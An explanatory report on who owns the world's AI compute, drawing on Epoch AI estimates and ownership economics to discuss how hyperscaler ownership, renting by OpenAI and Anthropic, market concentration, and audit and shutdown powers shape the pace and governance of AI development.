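# How the ownership of AI compute affects the speed and control of AI development

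## Owning, renting and controlling AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which sit by the thousand in data centres owned by technology companies, governments, research bodies or firms that rent out computing capacity. Who owns the chips affects how quickly a developer can get capacity, how many organisations can compete to build the best models, who can find out what the chips are being used for and who can switch them off. Money, chip supply and law also affect these things, and their effects are hard to separate from those of ownership, since a company that owns many chips usually had the money to buy them.

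### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed to render images. Nvidia is the leading designer of GPUs, and Google designs an alternative called the tensor processing unit (TPU). A cluster is a group of chips that fast networking connects into a single system, and a data centre is the industrial building that houses clusters along with their power and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts. Sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has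 the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion.

Training produces a model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes it as a cycle repeated billions of times: the chips analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and copy that update to one another. They exchange updates several times a second, which is why developers have traditionally put them all in one building. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies, and inference takes most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A regulator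 who wants to halt a training run has to reach only one or a few sites, but a finished model may be running anywhere somebody has a copy of its weights.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a fair guide to who holds how much hardware, but a poorer guide to how much work that hardware can do, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter a lot for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

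### Four ownership regimes

An ownership regime determines who owns AI chips and who decides what runs on them. The largest regime is private ownership by hyperscalers, the few companies with worldwide fleets of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that these five own over 70% of global AI compute. They use some of it for their own models and products, and all but Meta rent out much of the rest. State-owned clusters belong to a government or a government-controlled company. Public research compute is taxpayer-funded capacity that researchers or firms apply to use, as with the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe. In the rental market, customers buy time on someone else's chips, either from a hyperscaler's cloud division or from a neocloud, a newer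 company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Arrangements for AI compute can also be classified by who holds the decision rights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes control by private owners, by a central regulator, and by the users collectively, as in a well-run fishery. It counts the American and European research programmes as commons because they pool capacity for broad access. But pooling capacity is a weaker condition than governing it jointly, and the paper's own criterion is that most people affected by the rules should have a part in changing them. By that criterion, a programme in which officials set the rules and scientists apply for computing hours looks more like ordinary state provision.

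Common labels can mislead about who owns AI compute. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Sales to these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of the projects. Epoch AI's own "China" category includes chips that Chinese companies bought, whatever the companies' relation to the state. Companies can also obtain or supply compute in more than one way. Meta owns a very large stock of chips and also rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers.

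A single building can mix the regimes further. For example, a property developer could own the land and the shell, while an investment vehicle owns the chips and has pledged them to a bank, a neocloud runs them, and a frontier developer (an organisation that builds the most capable models) rents the whole site. The chips could also have left the United States under an export licence with conditions. These arrangements all exist in practice. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or data-centre developers co-own some of the compute it attributes to technology companies, and that other clusters serve as collateral for debt. Its table of the largest sites lists owners and users separately, with SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

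### What people mean by control

In the hypothetical building, the chips' owner, the host and the tenant could each claim control, but they would mean different things by it. The owner has legal title, and so may sell the chips, pledge them as collateral or take them back when a lease ends. The host is the company that physically operates the chips, and its engineers configure the network and can cut the power. The tenant's contract normally gives it the right to decide what the chips run, within any limits the host has set, so it can choose, for example, between training a new model and serving more customers. A government has authority over any of these powers if the owner, the host or the tenant is within its legal reach.

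*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, to try to measure how far US legal authority over compute extends abroad. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The US government can therefore claim authority over an American firm that operates a data centre in another country, even if that country provided the land and paid for the building. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment, which the study uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US-operated share of investment was 56%.

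These shares are provisional, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% by value. A government's legal authority over a site may also give it little practical control. Several governments can claim authority over the same site, and Richardson and colleagues point out that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell in response to concerns about control. It found that these products can increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, but often change how a buyer depends on foreign suppliers.

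### Ownership as the right to decide what a contract leaves open

A tenant can use AI chips, an investor can receive the profits and a host can control access to them, all without owning them. The standard economic account of what ownership adds comes from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986). Because contracts cannot list everything that might happen, the paper distinguishes specific rights, which the parties write down, from residual rights, which cover everything else, and defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. In its example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book does well and a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

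In their model, the two sides can bargain, so the second run will still take place if it is worth having. Ownership changes how they split the gain, because the printer can threaten to refuse, and the split they expect affects how much each side invests beforehand. Ownership is also never absolute, and the owner keeps only the rights that others don't hold or take. A lender may have to approve the sale of a machine that serves as collateral, and a government can take rights by force.

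When a developer rents a cluster for several years, the owner by default decides anything the lease doesn't cover. The lease will specify the number of chips, the price and the guaranteed hours. It may not specify whether an outside inspector can come in, who gets the first delivery of a new chip generation, or what happens if the developer's model causes unforeseen harm.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces ownership to one right, the right to exclude other people from an asset. In its example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon, the only possible customer, values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the training costs, and so does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper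 can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects half, or 120, and makes the investment. The skipper's power to bar the chef from the galley is enough to prevent the investment. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and frontier developers face it when they rent compute from their competitors.

Hart and Moore also argue that a firm can get part of the income from another firm's assets by contract, and needs to buy the assets only if it wants to decide how they are used. An investor in a chip-leasing vehicle may therefore have a large financial interest in a cluster but no say in how it is used.

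The theory does not fit AI data centres perfectly. It predicts that assets which are useless apart, like the hull and the galley, should have one owner, but companies routinely split the ownership of chips from that of the buildings and power supplies they depend on. Perhaps the contracts are complete enough to make this safe, or the sums are so large that the need for outside finance outweighs the theory's case for a single owner. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, report a more general criticism, that the approach seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies. Hart and Moore also tie the power to exclude others to ownership, while Sastry and colleagues tie it to possession, because whoever has the chip can disconnect it. When one company owns the chips and another operates them, the owner has the legal right to exclude others but the operator has the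 practical means to do so.

### Measuring pace, concentration, audit access and shutdown capacity

Pace is how fast a developer's usable compute and the capability of its models grow. Compute is easier to measure than capability. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. For individual developers, the closest public figure is often spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Neither figure exactly measures usable compute, because chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery, and spending can rise because prices do. Capability follows compute only loosely. General measures of performance improve smoothly as training compute increases, but Sastry and colleagues caution that ability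 at a particular task can jump without warning.

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold compute or control who can use it. It is usually measured by each organisation's share of the total, which depends on what is counted. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American operators had a small share of projects by number but a dominant share by value. Shares of ownership also differ from shares of use. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners, and Google's total includes chips used by outside customers as well as by its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

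Audit access is the ability of someone other than the developer to check what is trained or run, and how. Shutdown capacity is the practical and legal ability to stop a training run or a deployed model, and the time it takes. Neither can be measured by a single number, so it makes sense to ask who may see what, and who can stop what and how soon. Technology limits what can be checked or stopped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms by how close they are to use, and the table lists the most relevant ones.

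| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and usage data | Seeing | Usable now | Cover one provider at a time, and no chips on a developer's own premises |
| Software that classifies workloads | Seeing | Usable now with a cooperative provider | 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but no systematic tests against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Seeing | Usable now for coarse detection | Cannot alone tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
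| Meters on the chip | Seeing | Needs research | Up to four years to develop and four more to spread |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Stopping | Usable now | The customer can turn to another provider |
| Off-switches in the chip | Stopping | Needs research | Whoever holds the chip can tamper with it |
| Remote disablement | Stopping | Needs research | States that import chips will resist it |

Most methods of auditing compute that work today rely on a company that hosts the chips for others. A cloud company records chip-hours, network layout and power draw for its own billing, and an auditor could use those records. A developer that runs its own chips has no outside company keeping them. Grossman and Hart assumed that ownership makes no difference to information, because a buyer can write into a contract any audit that an owner could order. In a footnote they allowed that the right to audit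 might sometimes be a residual right, meaning one that the contract leaves unassigned and that therefore belongs to the asset's owner. For compute, this depends on whether a lease or a law provides for the audit in advance.

The scope of a shutdown order matters as much as how quickly it is carried out. A host can disconnect a cluster quickly, but if the same model is also running on two other companies' machines, the service continues until the last of them is disconnected too.

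### The case for compute as a lever, and the objections

Governments' interest in AI compute rests largely on an argument that Sastry and 18 colleagues made in 2024. They argued that compute matters a great deal to advanced AI, noting that the amount used for notable systems had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. They also argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is very concentrated. A government could therefore use it to see who is developing what, to steer capacity towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which of these uses would be desirable, and they listed threats to privacy and the centralisation of power among the risks.

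Sastry and colleagues argue that large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips, a great deal of power and buildings as large as several football fields. They concede that some sites could be underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside. A more serious difficulty is that training may be spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers to escape a reporting threshold. This is easier with training methods that need less frequent updates between computers. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory be hidden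 by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² operations each.

BLOOM was far smaller than today's frontier models, and the main argument for the premise is scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that decentralized training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. A rich company could more easily reach that scale by linking its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it says developers will probably build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Sites of that size would still be easy to spot. Inference is harder to detect because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues, many small deployments could together rival a frontier one without any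 of them crossing a detection threshold.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their specifications, but the amount used to train a model is a less reliable measure of how dangerous the model is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers report the figure themselves, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical means of checking such reports. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that falls under the threshold. These problems are a strong objection to fixed thresholds for models, but a much weaker one to counting hardware, which is how one measures the concentration of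 compute.

The AI chip supply chain depended on a few companies in 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Critics reply that this concentration is temporary, and chip design has become less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, and that Huawei's chips now supply more of China's AI compute than Nvidia's do, at least by rated speed. Supply remains limited at other stages of production. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks of 2025, and the four largest chip designers took around 90% of both, which left little for newcomers, however good their designs. Ansari worries that meters and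 off-switches inside chips might take eight years to become widespread, and that by then the few manufacturers who could be made to install them may have more rivals.

The premise most closely tied to ownership is excludability, meaning that people can be kept from using chips. Two users cannot have the same chip at the same moment, so anyone who wants one must own it or rent it. But shutting people out of chips does not shut them out of models, because weights can be copied and a copy runs on modest hardware. Training over the internet, if it ever reached the frontier, would also have no single point where anyone could be excluded. Ansari reports the most sceptical view, from Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of distributed computing infrastructure. That seems too strong while frontier training still needs hardware that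 very few organisations can assemble. The premise also leaves open who does the excluding. A government can go to the host when a developer rents, but no host can cut off a developer that owns and runs its own cluster. The government then has to act through the company it wants to stop.

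## Google and the hyperscalers that own most AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google probably owns more than any other company, and it trains frontier models on its own machines. But Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, used only about a third of the compute Google owned. Cloud customers and other Google products used much of the rest, and some chips were not yet running. OpenAI, which owns almost no chips, probably had about as much compute as DeepMind.

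### Who owns the chips

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which used Epoch AI's data.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
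| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, combined | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |

Smaller neoclouds probably own much of the remaining sixth. Google leads because of its TPUs. Its Nvidia chips alone come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Microsoft or Meta has.

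No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from chipmakers' sales. It uses revenue and estimated prices to calculate how many chips each vendor sold, then assigns them to owners. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not give each customer's share. Epoch AI takes those shares from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and checks some against the customers' capital spending. The analysts' figures implied that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. At that share, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget in 2025, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

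Hyperscalers also pay 5–10% less per chip than smaller buyers, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. When *h* is one half, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI raises its counts of their chips accordingly. TPUs don't have to be divided among owners in this way, because Google owned all of them until the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates their total at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

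The estimates omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI says are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. They also omit Nvidia's $21 billion inventory of unsold or undelivered goods. Epoch AI does not apply a strict legal test of ownership or break the totals down by country. It counts a chip when the maker records the sale rather than when the chip starts running.

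Epoch AI's publications give different totals for the world's AI compute, but most of the differences can be explained. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported just over 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI now gives a similar figure, 16 million, for September 2025, so the January figure was probably for an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts only chips in operation and gives 12 to 16 million for the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. An older Epoch AI estimate compares chips by their 16-bit speed instead of their 8-bit speed, so it isn't comparable with the newer ones.

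Estimates of the hyperscalers' share also vary. Epoch AI put it at about two-thirds in a newsletter, and an accounting error probably explains most of the difference from 71%. Epoch AI's data had also counted Oracle's Nvidia chips in the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents until Epoch AI (2026) corrected it on 15 April 2026. The five companies' 14.25 million H100-equivalents are 68% of the old total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected 20 million. Two weeks later Epoch AI added a category for chips smuggled into China, which it puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's sales figures already included those chips, so the new category should change which owners they are attributed to but not the total.

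### Google's chips and capital spending

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that also supplies them. Google received about two million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and some analysts expected production to pass four million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on the TPUs themselves in 2025, and several times as much on TPU data centres as a whole, including servers, networks and buildings. Google is also still a large customer of Nvidia, and provided about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. One industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI thinks Google would rather use TPUs but cannot get enough of them to fill its data centres.

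Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital spending of $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and about $90 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it raised its forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026), a Chinese trade report. It had spent $44.9 billion in the second quarter. It then spent a record $51.4 billion in the third, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), so it spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

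Google's parent, Alphabet, had capital spending $9.1 billion higher than its operating cash flow in the third quarter. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that Alphabet now borrows regularly, so its AI investments have to earn more than its rising cost of finance. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, stretching past 2031. The other hyperscalers are under similar pressure. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

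### How much of the fleet DeepMind uses

Google does not publish DeepMind's share of its chips. The best public clue is a statement by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes some of DeepMind's own work, because Google Cloud also sells Gemini to businesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

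DeepMind's compute = chips owned × fraction running × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

Epoch AI's median values give 4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57). The bracket equals 46%, so the result is about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.01 million to 2.55 million, or about a fifth to a half of the AI compute Google owned.

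| Use at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of chips owned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered but not yet running | 1.56 million | 31% |
| Outside cloud customers, including other developers' models | 1.11 million | 22% |
| DeepMind research and consumer Gemini | 0.97 million | 20% |
| Google's other products, such as advertising | 0.74 million | 15% |
| Gemini sold to businesses through Google Cloud | 0.60 million | 12% |

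Google's fleet grew so quickly in 2025 that a normal installation delay of a few months left nearly a third of its chips idle, so the idle chips do not mean that Google was being wasteful.

DeepMind's shares of the cloud and internal halves are the weakest inputs, and Epoch AI says they involve significant guesswork. It sets DeepMind's share of the cloud half at 35%, with a range of 20% to 60%, because business use of Gemini probably needed less compute than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models did. For the internal half, it relies partly on Alphabet's accounts, which show $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research. That is nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development budget that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, DeepMind's total, which also includes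 running Gemini for users, would be in the upper part of Epoch AI's range.

### Does owning chips make development faster?

The usual argument for integration is that an AI developer inside a company that owns chips doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin and can have chips designed around its models. The cost saving looks real. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full hourly cost of owning Google's TPUv7 is 44% lower than for Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar rated speed. DeepMind also pays no profit to an outside cloud company, and Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind's compute costs less than half as much as rented Nvidia chips.

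Much of that saving comes from the chip's design, though, which other companies can use too. Anthropic has long rented TPUs, and in late 2025 and early 2026 it ordered $21 billion of its own, which Epoch AI expects to take 10–20% of 2026 production. The part of the saving that depends on ownership is the cloud margin. But when customers are waiting for chips, Google forgoes that margin on every chip it gives DeepMind instead of renting out. That cost is large, since Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

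Any gain to Google from planning chips and models together is harder to measure, because H100-equivalents would miss the benefit of a better fit. But the growth figures do not show an integrated developer pulling ahead. By Epoch AI's medians, Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2025 and DeepMind's use of it grew 3.8-fold, while OpenAI's rented compute grew about 4.5-fold from a similar starting point. DeepMind's figure for 2024 could be anywhere from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents, so its true growth may have been faster or slower than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind at 1.58 million and OpenAI at 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with ranges that largely overlap.

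Microsoft and Amazon own more AI chips than anyone except Google, yet Epoch AI judges their internal laboratories much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models while owning almost no chips. Owning many chips therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for building leading models, although every leading developer has needed access to many.

An owner's other businesses also compete for its chips. Recommendation systems, which choose the advertisements and posts that people see, now run on large AI models and bring in a lot of money. Epoch AI thinks they took about half of the compute Meta was running at the end of 2025. That left Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier laboratory, with about 1 million H100-equivalents from a fleet of 2.3 million, even after adding a little rented capacity. Google's advertising revenue is similar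 to Meta's, and Google also needs chips for search, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

Google has not had enough computing capacity of its own to meet its commitments. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in July 2026 that supply remained tight and that Google would use more outside capacity in the third quarter while it built its own. Google had already agreed to lease GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, linked the need for outside capacity to demand from some very large cloud customers, and said the extra cost would pay off over the life of their contracts.

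Ownership clearly lets Google decide how to use chips it has not promised to others. Google could move the chips that serve Gemini to businesses, about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, to research if it were willing to disappoint those customers. OpenAI may have no such power over the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Google cannot as easily take back capacity that outside tenants have under contract, and Google Cloud had a $514 billion order backlog in July 2026.

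That discretion does not guarantee quick releases. Google postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer, while Pichai told analysts that the company was already putting a great deal of compute into Gemini 4, which it has since released. Owning too few chips was clearly not the cause of the delay. It is also hard to separate the effect of owning chips from the effect of having money. Google could afford to build its fleet because of its advertising income, and a company that rented chips and had the same income might have grown just as fast.

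### How concentrated ownership is

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. It runs from near zero, for many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Google's 25% of AI compute contributes 625 points, Microsoft's share about 306, Amazon's 156, Meta's 127 and Oracle's 25, for a total of roughly 1,240. CoreWeave and SpaceXAI together add about 25 more. Nobody knows exactly how the remaining fifth or so is divided, but if each of the other owners is smaller than CoreWeave, they can add at most about 90. The index is therefore between about 1,265 and 1,360. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so by that standard ownership of AI chips is moderately concentrated.

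The market for cloud services is more concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the research firm Synergy estimates Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's share was 20%, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026), which leaves 47% for Amazon and Google. However those two split it, the three companies contribute at least 1,500 points to the index. This market includes ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, and it excludes the chips that companies keep for themselves, which is why Meta is a large owner of AI compute but not a large cloud company.

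The cloud market grew to $168 billion in the third quarter. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports, using Synergy's figures, that Google's share rose three percentage points from a year earlier and Amazon's fell three. Amazon still led, with cloud revenue of $46 billion, or about 27% of the market (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. The leading cloud companies are thus becoming more equal in size, even as the five hyperscalers' combined share of AI chips has grown and public bodies' share of large AI clusters has shrunk since 2019.

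Competition authorities have concentrated on Amazon and Microsoft. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, that technical barriers and fees for moving data out discouraged customers from switching, and that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage. It recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would let it set conduct rules for each. The recommendation did not cover Google, whose British share was much smaller.

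In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers have extra duties towards customers and competitors. The Commission aimed to finish in about a year. Google had complained to the Commission about Microsoft's licensing in 2024, and withdrew the complaint after the investigations began. From January 2027, a separate European law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers.

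These measures could make it cheaper for a developer to switch cloud providers, and so weaken the hold-up problem that Hart and Moore describe. But they would not increase the supply of chips or address how an owner divides its chips between its own laboratory and the rivals that rent from it. Ownership gives Google in particular the power to decide that division.

### Who can inspect or stop Google

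Because Google hosts DeepMind's computing itself, outsiders must rely on what Google discloses and what they can observe from a distance. Epoch AI identifies Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, as the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024, with capacity equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. But outsiders cannot tell which of the chips there are training a model and which are ranking advertisements.

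The top of Epoch AI's error range for DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom, and Google could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing one number. The ratio is about 1.7 for OpenAI, which has disclosed its total power capacity, and less than 1.3 for SpaceXAI, whose chips are nearly all in two well-studied data centres. The difference comes as much from disclosure as from ownership, since SpaceXAI also owned its data centres.

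The law gives some outsiders more access. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission once a model's training passes the threshold for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and require the company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that do not comply. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Neither law provides for inspectors in the data centre, so an employee may know more about a training run than any regulator does. Protecting whistleblowers is therefore especially important when the developer runs its own data centres.

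Google's engineers can easily stop a training run and, because they save copies of the weights along the way, resume it later. The authority to order a stop rests with the managers of DeepMind and Google, then with Alphabet's board, and finally with its shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. DeepMind has no independent right to refuse such an order. It spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that May.

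Stopping a finished model would be more disruptive. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in July 2026, and Gemini is also built into Google Search and other products. Google can in principle withdraw a model from all its own machines at once, but it also sells versions of Gemini that run on customers' premises. Google's managers would also lose revenue from their own products if they ordered a shutdown.

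A court or government that wanted to cut off Google's AI computing would normally have to act through Alphabet. An electricity supplier could cut power to a site, but that would also shut down everything else running there. Nvidia and Broadcom could withhold future chips, but that would not affect the ones already installed. Other companies could disconnect Google directly only from the capacity it rents from them. Google can likewise disconnect its own cloud customers, including Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors.

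## OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from their competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips that train and run their models, but rent them from cloud companies. Renting let them grow without first raising the money to build data centres, and in 2025 both developers' compute grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips. In return, they signed long contracts, many of which require payment whether or not they use the capacity, and they now depend on suppliers, several of which sell competing models.

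### How much compute each developer uses

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in those two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and half to serve users.

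The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
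| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a guess by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2, a chip designed by Amazon, accounted for about 52% of that power and delivered 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the remaining Nvidia and Google chips. At the median estimate of 1,380 megawatts, these assumptions give about 541,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 and 647,000 of other chips, or 1.19 million in total.

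Spending figures suggest a wider gap between the two companies. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, according to the memo. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Amazon's and Google's chips are also cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's median estimates.

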